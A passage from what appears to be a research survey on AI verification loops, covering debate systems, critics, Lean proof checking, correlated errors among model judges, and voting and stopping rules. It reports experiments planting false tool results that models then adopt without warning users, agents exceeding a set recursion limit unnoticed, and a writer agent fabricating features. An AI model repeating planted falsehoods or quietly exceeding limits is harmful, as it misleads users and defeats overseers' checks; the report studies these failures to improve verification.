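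Jeong and colleagues report that Tool-MAD improves on the best earlier debate system, MADKE, by up to 5.5%. MADKE retrieves evidence once, before the debate starts. The 5.5% is a lead of 5.5 percentage points on one of four tests with GPT-4o-mini, and the average lead was 3.0 points. Each test had 200 claims, so 5.5 points is 11 claims, and the margin of error on Tool-MAD's score is about six points either way. With Llama 3.3 70B, the average lead grew to 17.5 points, but MADKE scored below Llama working alone, so it was a weak baseline.

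A more informative experiment kept the debate procedure and changed only the tools. The figures are accuracy in percent with GPT-4o-mini. FEVEROUS and FAVIQ are two more collections of claims to check.

| Set-up | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FAVIQ | AVeriTeC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no tools | 62.0 | 37.0 | 56.0 | 33.0 | 47.0 |
| Debate, no tools | 62.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 51.8 |
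| Debate, both search the web | 67.0 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 55.5 | 62.9 |
| Debate, both search Wikipedia | 67.5 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 56.5 | 63.3 |
| Debate, one tool each | 73.0 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 71.0 |

Debate without tools added about five points. Giving both debaters the same tool added about 11 more, and giving them different tools added another eight. Rewriting the queries between rounds never added more than 2.5 points. Adding a second source therefore seems to have helped more than searching the same source again, which fits the weak results for repeated searching in the Pavlíček study.

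This gain may not require debate, since Jeong and colleagues didn't test a single agent with both tools. Their only single agent with a tool searched only Wikipedia and averaged 44.0%, less than the model without tools. They also don't report how many model calls or tokens they used. A full debate needs about a dozen calls for queries and answers, plus more for scoring and the judge, but they didn't compare it with a vote among the same number of independent answers.

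A live web search can also find a published fact-check of the claim being tested, and Jeong and colleagues don't describe removing such pages. Sometimes the search finds facts newer than the expected answer. For one claim about a police department in Fort Myers, the web debater found that the police chief had recently died, but the expected answer dated from before the death. Both debaters had good sources, and the right verdict depended on the date the claim referred to.

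### Checking facts from memory

*MAVEN* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar roles without any tools. A skeptic questions a draft, a responder defends it, a researcher checks the facts, and a judge accepts the draft, rejects it or asks for a new plan. The researcher prompts the model to recall facts instead of looking them up, then saves the results as verified. The system keeps these facts even if it starts a new plan.

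Asking a model directly about a fact in its answer can help, because it may recall the fact correctly even if it got it wrong in the longer answer. But a model that learned the wrong year for Krakatoa's eruption will probably confirm that year, and the system will then keep it as verified.

The measured gains in accuracy are small. Yao and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 and 300 questions from each of four tests:

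| Test | Model alone (%) | With MAVEN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA, science questions | 95.67 | 96.33 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 85.67 | 90.00 |
| HaluEval, spotting invented content | 96.33 | 98.33 |
| StrategyQA, multi-step questions | 81.33 | 82.00 |

Only the gain on TruthfulQA is more than a few questions. On HaluEval, the system sent 96.3% of the questions down a shorter path instead of the full loop, so the skeptic and the researcher can explain little of the gain there.

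Yao and colleagues compared MAVEN with stronger baselines than Jeong and colleagues used. Their ten baselines include Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1, and at least one was more accurate than MAVEN on every test. They attribute this partly to the skeptic, whose questions can lead the system to revise right answers or hedge when a question is easy.

MAVEN did better on explanation quality, according to both GPT-4o and five PhD students. On the question of whether goldfish are harder to care for than isopods, the first draft already had the right answer, and the loop added a technical account of the bacteria in an aquarium. A more detailed explanation written from memory also contains more statements that nobody has checked against a source.

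With GPT-4o-mini, MAVEN gained 4.7 points on TruthfulQA and 0.7 on OpenBookQA, no more than debate without tools gained on average in the Tool-MAD experiment, where the large improvements came from retrieval. The two systems' scores aren't comparable, because their tests don't overlap. MAVEN also used between 10,600 and 44,800 tokens per question, depending on the test, and Yao and colleagues didn't give the plain model the same budget for repeated attempts.

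### When the evidence is false

A checker that relies on tools can also make mistakes when a tool returns a wrong result. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 31 mathematics problems and tools for solving them. In some trials, a hidden program replaced one tool result with a plausible wrong one. For example, it returned only the solution 8 for x² − 11x + 24 = 0, which also has the solution 3. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

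| Condition | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| True results, no checking | 100 | 100 |
| One false result, no checking | 72.4 | 81.5 |
| One false result, compulsory review of the solution | 100 | 100 |
| One false result, optional review by a fresh copy of the model | 79.3 | 80.0 |
| One false result, optional check by another method | 79.3 | 84.6 |

The optional checks made little difference because the models seldom used them. They called a verifier in only 26 of 109 trials and gave the right answer in 25 of those. That success rate doesn't show that the verifiers were nearly perfect, since a model may call one mainly when it has already detected signs of an error. A developer who wants a check to happen should build it into the procedure rather than leave it optional.

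Recovery was also easier than it would often be in practice. The models could have solved these problems without tools. The program also falsified only one result per trial, so a model that repeated the same call got the true value. In 11 of the 55 trials with compulsory review, the model did this. A tool with a permanent fault would have given the same wrong value.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with altered results from three tools. The models repeated the false content in 68.0% of cases with web search, 40.1% with summaries from another agent and 35.5% with a program that runs code. Trusting search over memory is often sensible because facts change, but the models also adopted the false search result 56.4% of the time on questions they could answer correctly without a tool. For example, all 14 models knew without searching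 that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading altered search results. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted false search results in roughly half of cases.

Some models repeated false tool results even when their reasoning contained signs of the error. When two Qwen models gave a false number from the code tool as their answer, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across the search and code tests, the 14 models warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that contained false content. The Labor Day judge similarly reasoned soundly but gave the wrong verdict. A loop that passes on only the final verdict loses the doubts in the reasoning, which could have triggered another check.

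Instructions made models somewhat less likely to adopt false tool results. When Yang and colleagues instructed six models to investigate conflicts with further tool calls, adoption of false code results fell from 40.2% to 30.4%, and adoption of false search results fell from 75.4% to 70.0%, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right. Instructing the models to compare each result with their existing knowledge lowered adoption of false search results further, to 67.6%, but accuracy with true search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%.

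The results on summaries may matter most for verification loops, since one agent often reports to another. In a test with questions about long documents, the models repeated a false claim from another agent's report 94.7% of the time. A checker that also receives the original passage has a chance of spotting the mistake.

Both experiments used planted errors, so they measure what happens after a tool fails, not how often tools fail. They don't contradict the gains from the code-running critic in the data-cleaning tests, where the results were genuine.

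### Proof checkers

Formal mathematics offers the strongest grounding available. A proof written in the language Lean is detailed enough for a small program, the *kernel*, to check every step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that if a proof passes and relies on no unproved assumptions, it can be wrong only if the kernel is wrong.

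The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 is an extreme example of this. It is 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to check by hand. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran checks on it the day it was released. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists these checks, which found that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems used only three standard axioms. Two independently written kernels also accepted the full proof.

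A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the result on the grounds that the formal statement of the hypothesis is correct, the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and several checkers accept the proof.

Two of those grounds concern the statement because the kernel checks only the proof, as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) give a simple example in *ProofVMM*. The square root of ab is never more than (a + b)/2 when a and b are zero or greater. If an AI agent writes the theorem only for a and b of at least 1, the kernel will accept a valid proof, but that proof doesn't cover smaller numbers. They also audited a project on fast multiplication in which five of the ten parts had the status "proved". Three of those five established the full claim, and the other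 two covered only special cases.

AI judges can help compare a formal statement with the original, but they make mistakes. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash passed as faithful were weaker than the original claims. GPT-6 Sol wrongly passed none, but it recognised only 52.4% of the faithful statements.

A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it is supposed to confirm. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Such a mismatch doesn't undermine the theorem if the formal statement is right, but the Lean check then gives no assurance about the written argument.

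Comparing the statements is at least a small job, since a statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof. Most factual claims can't be reduced in this way. No axioms imply that Krakatoa erupted in 1883, so a checker has to find a record of the eruption, decide whether to trust it, and judge whether it settles the claim. Code falls in between, because tests can expose a fault but can't rule out failure on untested inputs.

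## How independent the critic is from the generator

A critic with good evidence can still miss the same error as the generator, especially if both are copies of one model. Developers can make a critic more independent in three ways. They can give it a *fresh context*, so it reads the finished answer without the generator's reasoning. They can use a *different model*. Or they can give it *different information*, such as a source the generator never saw.

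Which kind of critic helps depends on where the error came from. Suppose the generator dated the Krakatoa eruption to 1885 because it misread its own notes. A fresh copy of the model, without those notes, may give the correct year, 1883. If the model learned the wrong year in training, the copy will probably repeat it, but a different model may have learned the right one. If most models learned the same wrong year from the same websites, only a critic that looks up a historical record is likely to find the error.

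### How shared misses weaken a check

Suppose that a generator and a critic each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they miss exactly the same faults, 20% survive and the critic has contributed nothing. For anything in between, let m be the miss rate and φ the correlation between the two sets of misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The share of faults that both miss is

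m² + φ·m(1 − m)

| φ | Faults that both miss | Share of the generator's misses that the critic catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 32% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 0% |

In every row, the critic would detect 80% of the faults in a general collection. But a loop needs it to catch the faults this generator leaves behind, and at φ = 0.4 it catches fewer than half of those. A detection rate from a public benchmark can therefore make a loop look much safer than it is.

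### Different models, similar mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the main test of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of effectively independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

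n_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges whose errors correlate at φ = 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that above about 2.6. On the main test, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two further tests, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges agreed on 319 items in the main test and were wrong on 29 of them, whereas independent judges would almost never have made a unanimous mistake.

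Some of these mistakes may be reasonable interpretations. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. If the models all interpret an ambiguous sentence in the same reasonable way, but most people interpreted it differently, the method counts that as a shared error.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The rate expected by chance is 33%, according to the blog post *We're All Wrong in the Same Places*. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A developer who wants a critic that is both strong and independent may therefore have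 few to choose from.

Shared mistakes can be worse in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, argues that most of this overlap comes from some questions being harder than others. Adjusting for difficulty reduced the typical agreement between models across 27,842 questions from 0.50 to about zero. Kohli also adjusted for difficulty but found that it explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on the main test. Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement among people, while Zinner inferred it from the models' own results. Zinner's method therefore treats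 a question that most models miss because of a common misconception as hard, which removes the misconception from the measure of shared error.

A mistake shared by the generator and critic does the same damage whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If a question is hard for every model, using a critic from a second company won't help much. Zinner also found little match between which models failed together and which companies made them, so the number of companies in a panel is a poor guide to its independence.

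Shared errors also distort the scores models give each other. Suppose a judge is right on 70% of questions and marks answers as correct when they match its own. Two other models are also right 70% of the time. One makes exactly the judge's mistakes and scores 100%. The other makes unrelated mistakes and never picks the same wrong answer as the judge, so it scores 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The judge favours the similar model without any preference for its style. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that correlation affects evaluations in which one model judges another.

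King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than expert human ones by every measure they could construct. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, points out that ChatGPT judged the reviews and one of Anthropic's Opus models wrote the AI ones, and cites the criticism that AIs think alike. Former editors also compared the reviews, so the result doesn't depend on ChatGPT alone, but Li doubts that they read the papers closely enough to judge scientific depth.

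A check triggered by disagreement among judges can miss mistakes they all make. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used models from three companies to decide whether a review had found an error planted in a paper. The models agreed on 93.5% of 4,084 decisions. Split or low-confidence verdicts went to a judge that could see the whole paper, so a confident mistake shared by all three models would have skipped that check. For numerical errors, the researchers also ran a calculation, which doesn't depend on how similar the judges are.

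### Nine adjudicators and a rejected paper

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) repeated the stages of peer review with AI models on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Eight models from different developers reviewed each paper, went through rebuttal and discussion, and passed their reviews to an AI acting as area chair, the person who recommends a decision. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (December 2026) reported that in one case from the study, nine AI adjudicators unanimously accepted a paper that a conference had rejected.

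The adjudicators accepted the paper after reading reviews by other AI systems. When they read the human reviews, most of them rejected it, as the conference had. Across the experiment, all nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of submissions when they had AI reviews and on 5.8% when they had human reviews.

The comparison favours the human reviews because the conference based its decision on them, so an adjudicator given the same reviews should agree with the conference more often, even if the AI reviews were equally good. The conference's decision is also an unreliable standard. In 2021 the NeurIPS conference sent some papers to two independent committees, and *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) notes that 23% of the decisions differed. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The unanimous acceptance may have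 been a mistake, but the experiment can't show that it was.

The evidence that AI reviewers share errors is stronger. A single AI reviewer's scores agreed with human scores about as well as another human's did. But eight AI reviewers together were only as useful as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors. Their pooled reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised, though this measure doesn't count valid concerns that only the AI reviewers raised.

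Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using a more varied set of models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* likewise found that AI reviewers of ICLR 2026 submissions agreed too much, both on the same paper and across papers. Human reviewers may be losing some of their advantage, since *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that conference reviews of the same paper increasingly raise the same points.

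### The argument that voting does the work

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) examines how much of the gain from debate comes from the conversation and how much from having several answers. Five copies of a small model debated questions from seven tests. The table gives average accuracy in percent when every copy could see all the others' answers.

| Method | Responses per question | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
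|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Vote among five answers | 5 | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 15 | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Vote after three rounds | 20 | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Vote after five rounds | 30 | 70.5 | 67.6 |

With Qwen, the vote's advantage over two rounds of debate comes entirely from the arithmetic test, where the vote was right 99% of the time and two rounds of debate lowered that to 76%. Without arithmetic, the vote averages 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, the vote was ahead on five of the seven tests. Debate did not improve accuracy enough to justify the extra responses with either model.

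Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model of debate. A small example with five agents and two possible answers shows how it works:

1. Each agent spreads ten units of belief over the answers, six on the right one and four on the wrong one. It answers at random in proportion, so it is right 60% of the time.
2. A majority vote among the five is right 68% of the time. With more agents this approaches 100%, because the right answer is the likeliest one.
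3. In a round of debate, each agent sees all five answers, including its own, and adds one unit of belief for each.
4. On average three of the five answers are right. An agent's belief in the right answer grows from 6 out of 10 to 9 out of 15, which is still 60%.
5. The same calculation applies in every later round.

A single debate can raise or lower the agents' belief in the right answer. Each agent's belief rises to 11/15, or 73%, if all five start with the right answer, and falls to 7/15, or 47%, if only one does. These changes average out to zero, so the belief is a *martingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The debate also makes the agents more alike, because they all react to the same five answers. In the example, a vote after one round is right about 67.5% of the time, slightly less often than the vote before it.

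The argument assumes that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them, that a right answer has no more influence than a wrong one, and that no agent brings in new information. It also assumes that the agents start with the same beliefs, or at least that each agent's belief equals the average of its neighbours', which is how *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) states the condition.

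These assumptions don't hold when a critic provides evidence. Suppose agents give a right answer twice the weight of a wrong one because a source or a calculation supports it. The average belief in the example then rises from 60% to about 66% after one round, and it can keep rising. If one agent finds the 1888 report on Krakatoa, the other four have a reason to accept its date even if they had all given a different one, whereas a vote would ignore the report.

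*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) likewise argues that confidence improves debate if agents are more confident when they are right. It also argues that more varied first answers help because at least one is more likely to be right. Choi and colleagues themselves improved debate by giving correct responses more influence. Other theorists have proved that, under different assumptions, debate can beat a vote, so the mathematics doesn't rule out a benefit from debate in general.

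### Agreement without better answers

The extra weight can also go to a wrong answer. If a fluent but mistaken argument persuades agents more than a plain correct one, their average belief in the right answer falls with each round. Wynn and colleagues, in a 2025 paper cited by *Tree-of-Concerns*, found that open debate can make agents conform and perform worse. For example, Bertalanič and Fortuna saw small models abandon right answers during debates.

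Conformity isn't limited to small models. When the eight reviewers in the conference experiment read each other's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores, according to Newsroom America. Anyone who saw only the final scores would have mistaken the agreement for extra confirmation. The scores from before the discussion are better evidence of how many reviewers reached a view independently, so a loop should save them.

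### Separate duties and separate information

Some developers limit what each agent can see instead of asking it to think independently. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, borrows this idea from institutions such as auditing, where the person who prepares the accounts doesn't approve them. The system, called the Perseverance Composition Engine, writes documents with three main roles:

- The Composer drafts the text.
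- The Corroborator has all the source material and checks whether it supports the draft.
- The Critic sees the draft and the assignment but not the sources, and judges whether the argument is clear and complete.

The Critic can't see the sources, because a reader who knows them may fill gaps in an argument without noticing. The software blocks its access, so this doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction. In this report's terms, the Corroborator is an external critic and the Critic is an internal one, and a draft has to satisfy both.

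Waites reports on 474 small writing and editing projects, of which the system completed 69%. The Corroborator classed 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. Completed projects took 4.3 rounds on average and cost $0.29, and their quality scores rose by 79% between the first submission and acceptance. In one project, the Composer had to describe the system itself, and the Corroborator rejected six drafts in a row because they included plausible features that didn't exist. In another, the system had to write a literature review from raw search transcripts that didn't contain enough material. Over five rounds, it went from inventing content to declining the task and proposing alternatives.

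These observations come from a working system, with no comparison group. The 52% figure is based on the Corroborator's own judgments, so it may include false alarms. Quality scores rise partly because the system keeps revising until a draft passes. All the agents ran on Claude 4.5 models, and the system wrote the paper about itself under human direction. Waites calls for controlled experiments, which would have to run the same projects with a Critic that can read the sources.

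Parmar and colleagues made such a comparison in data cleaning and got the opposite result. Isolating the agents' tasks lowered the share of valid steps in cleaning plans by 6.0 percentage points, which they attribute to the agents having unequal information. The drop could be chance (p = 0.084). Hiding which agent had written a response raised the share by 2.2 points, which could easily be chance too.

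The two findings are compatible if the effect of withholding information depends on which information is withheld. Waites withholds the sources only from an agent whose job doesn't require them, and the agent that checks facts sees everything. A critic of a cleaning plan needs the table and the purpose of the cleaning to test its own objections, so restricting either lowers its accuracy. It is safer to hide other agents' opinions until a critic has written down its own, as Tree-of-Concerns does with its skeptics, while leaving the source material open. Giving agents different sources can also help if they then share what they find, as the debaters with separate search tools in Tool-MAD did.

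### The same model with a fresh context

A second copy of the generator is the easiest critic to set up, and it can be better than a different model. If the generator misses 20% of faults and a fresh copy's misses have a correlation of 0.4 with the generator's, the copy catches 48% of the faults the generator missed. A weaker model from another company that misses 60% of all faults catches only 40% of those, even if its misses are independent of the generator's. To catch more than the copy does, it would have to miss fewer than 52% of faults, and a weak model may also raise more false alarms.

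The 0.4 comes from Kohli's measurements of different models, and two copies of one model could easily share more of their misses than that. At a correlation of 0.6, the copy catches only 32%, and the weaker outside model catches more. The choice of critic therefore depends on this correlation, which few developers have measured. They can estimate it by collecting faults that the generator left in its own work and counting how many each candidate critic finds.

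Some evidence suggests that a fresh context helps on its own. DeepSeek's mathematics model judged a proof it had just written more leniently than a separate critic did, and *Contextual Drag* gives a reason to keep wrong drafts out of the critic's view. But in the data-cleaning tests, a separate critic with code barely beat a single agent with code, so separation may matter less once both can compute the answer.

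A fresh context can't remove a mistake that the model would make from scratch. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* examined 45 attempts by three models at competition problems. In two of the 11 failures, different models independently reached the same wrong answer through the same invalid step. Eight of the others were correct approaches that ran out of space, so the sample gives little evidence of how common shared reasoning errors are. When such an error occurs, a copy of the model is likely to accept the invalid step, and a model from another company may too. With a calculation or a source passage, the checker can reject the step without relying on either model's judgement.

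## Combining verdicts, stopping, and storing criticism

A loop that uses several checkers on one output needs a rule for combining their verdicts into a decision. Suppose three checkers each wrongly approve 10% of bad outputs and wrongly reject 10% of good ones, and their errors are independent.

| The loop accepts an output if | Bad outputs accepted | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| any one checker approves | 27.1% | 0.1% |
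| a majority approves | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| all three approve | 0.1% | 27.1% |

A majority vote reduces both errors, while the other two rules nearly eliminate one and almost triple the other. The best choice depends on how much harm each error does and how common bad outputs are. Requiring all three checkers to approve would reject about 244 of 900 good outputs and accept almost none of 100 bad ones, while a majority vote would reject about 25 good outputs and accept about three bad ones. In practice, checkers share many errors. If these three always made the same mistakes, all three rules would accept 10% of bad outputs and reject 10% of good ones.

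Nie and colleagues name these rules by what it takes to reject an output. "Pessimistic voting" rejects if any judgement does, which is the same as requiring unanimous approval, while "optimistic voting" rejects only if every judgement does. In their tests, more votes from the same model helped only up to a point, because extra votes give a more precise estimate of the verdict the model tends to reach but don't make that verdict more accurate.

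They also calculate how much work a loop leaves for the experts who review whatever it accepts. Let p be the share of solutions that are valid, s the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. For each valid solution the loop accepts, the experts review this many solutions on average:

1 + (1 − p)(1 − s) / (p(1 − f))

If 5% of solutions are valid and f is 0.05, a vote that catches 38.4% of invalid solutions leaves about 13 solutions to review for each valid one. OSVerify, which caught 70.4% by confirming individual errors, would leave about seven.

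### One missing record or three

The rule matters a great deal when a program checks references. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested tools that look for false references, such as those that cite papers invented by a language model or list the wrong authors for real papers. In one analysis, they kept the same three databases and changed only the rule for flagging a reference. The last two columns apply their results to 1,000 references, 20 of them false, the rate they consider realistic for a conference.

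| Flag a reference if it is missing from | False ones flagged | Real ones flagged | False ones flagged, of 20 | Real ones flagged, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any database | 83.5% | 72.9% | 17 | 714 |
| most databases | 41.7% | 20.1% | 8 | 197 |
| all three databases | 25.1% | 4.9% | 5 | 48 |

Flagging a reference as soon as one search finds nothing works badly, because each database covers only part of the literature and a real paper is often missing from one of them. AI agents with access to databases tended to do this anyway.

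Kim and colleagues recommend calling such a reference uncertain instead. Their own tool does this, and sends only the uncertain references to a model that can search further. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the system flagged 99.0% of false references and 3.7% of real ones. When Sonnet judged every reference itself, with the same tool as an option, it also flagged 99.0% of the false ones, but 43.1% of the real ones. The two-stage result is probably too favourable, because they developed the tool alongside the benchmark.

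### Several approvals in a row

A loop can also require one checker to approve the same output several times, as the Huang and Yang pipeline does with its five clean passes. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) calculates the effects of such a rule. If each check wrongly rejects 10% of right answers, only 59% of right answers pass five independent checks. Stopping at the first rejection reduces the average number of checks to 1.1 for a wrong answer that each check catches 90% of the time, but the rule still rejects just as many right answers.

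### A panel that could not approve anything

A unanimity rule can fail completely if the software counts a technical fault as a vote. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that searched for a proof of an open problem in coding theory. The problem is how much of a two-way conversation an adversary can erase before the receiver can no longer recover the message. Earlier work had placed the answer between 3/5 and 2/3.

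Xu and colleagues ran the system three times, each time with a different model writing the proofs. The runs took 186 hours in total and cost $5,694. Of 37 attempts, 12 produced a claimed full solution, which went to three verifiers: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system would accept a proof only if all three approved it.

In 10 of the 12 cases, the Claude verifier gave no judgement. Eight times the software couldn't parse its reply, and twice the call to the model failed. The software stored all 10 failures as rejections, so even a perfect proof could not have passed. The runs finished normally, and the stored verdicts didn't distinguish technical faults from real rejections.

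It makes sense to keep an unchecked proof from passing and to require unanimity for a claim this large, but together the two rules mean that a technical failure in any one review rejects the proof. Even if each of three reviews failed only 5% of the time, the panel would reject 14% of good proofs for technical reasons alone. Xu and colleagues suggest storing a failed review as an abstention and alerting the operator. The system could then run that review again.

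*VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that language models had written to check the work of AI agents. Some of these programs rejected every test case for their task, good or bad, and they accounted for 88% to 96% of all false rejections in the archived results. Developers can check for this problem by giving a panel work they know is correct, such as a proof of a solved problem, and seeing whether it passes.

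In three of the 12 cases, Gemini approved a proof that GPT-5.4 rejected. All three proofs claimed that the answer was exactly 2/3. Xu and colleagues point out that a system relying on Gemini alone would have announced a solution three times. But no expert has ruled on these proofs, so the main evidence against them is another model's opinion. The experiment also can't show whether a second model was necessary, because Gemini might have rejected the proofs itself on a second review.

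Ignoring failed reviews can produce ties. Claude gave a judgement in only two of the 12 cases, so in at least one of the three disagreements the remaining votes were split one to one. A panel that can lose a member needs a rule for ties, and perhaps a minimum number of working reviews.

### Critics that always find something

If a critic keeps objecting, the loop needs another stopping condition. *ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system that writes its own code for scoring experiments. A builder writes the code, and a critic reviews it without having seen the builder's conversation. If the critic finds no critical faults, a tester runs automated tests. The loop ends when all the tests pass or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

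Hogan and colleagues set that maximum because a model told to find problems will keep finding them. In their experience, the loop fixes every substantive problem within five to ten rounds, after which the critic raises only minor or stylistic points. They give no counts to support this, so the range is a rough guide at best.

The examples show that the critic can be useful and that loops can end before reaching the limit. In a traffic-forecasting project, the critic found that the code could include data from the period it was meant to predict, and that one error measure used the wrong seasonal interval. The builder fixed both faults, the critic approved the new version, and all 23 tests passed.

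In a project on exchange rates, the critic found that the code used a day's closing price before it would have been available. It also raised a smaller issue, which the system noted for later. Separating critical faults from minor ones let the loop finish with the smaller issue still open.

A fixed limit can still cut off a difficult case or waste rounds on an easy one. DARE's accuracy kept rising until the fifth round. Developers also need to check that a limit works. VIVA LA VIDA was supposed to limit its provers to calling other provers five levels deep. The limit held for GPT-5.4, but the Claude run reached 8 levels and the Gemini run reached 108, and nothing in the output showed that the limit had failed.

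### Stopping when the recorded beliefs settle

Models often misjudge their own certainty, so asking a model whether it has finished is an unreliable way to decide when to stop a loop. VerifyAgent, the system described in *Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026), instead stops when its written record of beliefs has nearly stopped changing. It checks research hypotheses against published papers by breaking each hypothesis into claims and labeling each claim supported, contested, refuted or unknown. Every supported claim must come with a short quotation from a paper's abstract.

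An advocate looks for evidence in favour of the claims, a skeptic challenges those marked as supported, and an arbitrator updates the labels. The system then asks the user questions about unsettled points and revises the record. To decide whether to continue, it calculates

ΔB = m / max(n₁, n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of claims before and after the revision, and m is the number of claims whose label changed or whose confidence moved by more than 0.10. The loop stops when ΔB is below 0.10. For a record that has 12 claims throughout, one changed claim gives a ΔB of 0.083 and the loop stops, while two give 0.167 and the loop runs again.

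Eze acknowledges that the rule compares only claims worded identically before and after a revision, so m leaves out any claim that the system added, dropped or reworded. If a revision reworded all 12 claims and reversed half of them, ΔB would be 0 and the loop would stop in the middle of a major change. Giving each claim a permanent number would avoid much of this problem.

Eze tested the rule against fixed schedules of one and three rounds, using 40 hypotheses and DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open-weight model from 2025. A run counted as stopping too early if more than 30% of its claims were still unresolved, and as running too long if it continued after the beliefs had settled.

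| Stopping rule | Stopped too early | Ran too long | Model calls | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΔB below 0.10 | 77.5% | 0% | 8.28 | 1.05 |
| Always one round | 87.5% | 0% | 8.00 | 1.00 |
| Always three rounds | 85.0% | 62.5% | 19.52 | 2.92 |

The rule used less than half as many calls as three fixed rounds, but the setup almost always made it stop after one round. Instead of a user's answers, the system received a standard reply saying that there was no further context, so ΔB was 0 after the first round in 36 of the 40 runs. The rule therefore behaved almost exactly like a fixed schedule of one round, and any advantage over that schedule rests on the other four runs.

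The experiment shows that the loop stops when it receives nothing new, but it doesn't show when the loop would stop if each round added evidence, which is when a flexible rule is needed. Eze also didn't compare the rule with asking the model whether it had finished.

A settled record may still be wrong, and Eze had no verified answers to compare it with. A separate test checked whether the quotations supported the claims they came with. They did not for 21.7% of claims, compared with 25.9% when one model reviewed its own work, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

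### Answering only when the answer survives a challenge

A loop can also end without giving an answer. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) use the verifier's verdict to decide whether to answer a multiple-choice question or abstain. They call the method *prover-verifier deliberation*, and it works like this:

1. The prover picks an answer and supports it with three to five separate claims and a short argument.
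2. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the claim that looks weakest.
3. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer, and the verifier judges again. If the verifier hasn't accepted after 12 turns, the attempt counts as rejected.
4. The system reports the answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. Other questions can go to a stronger model or a person.

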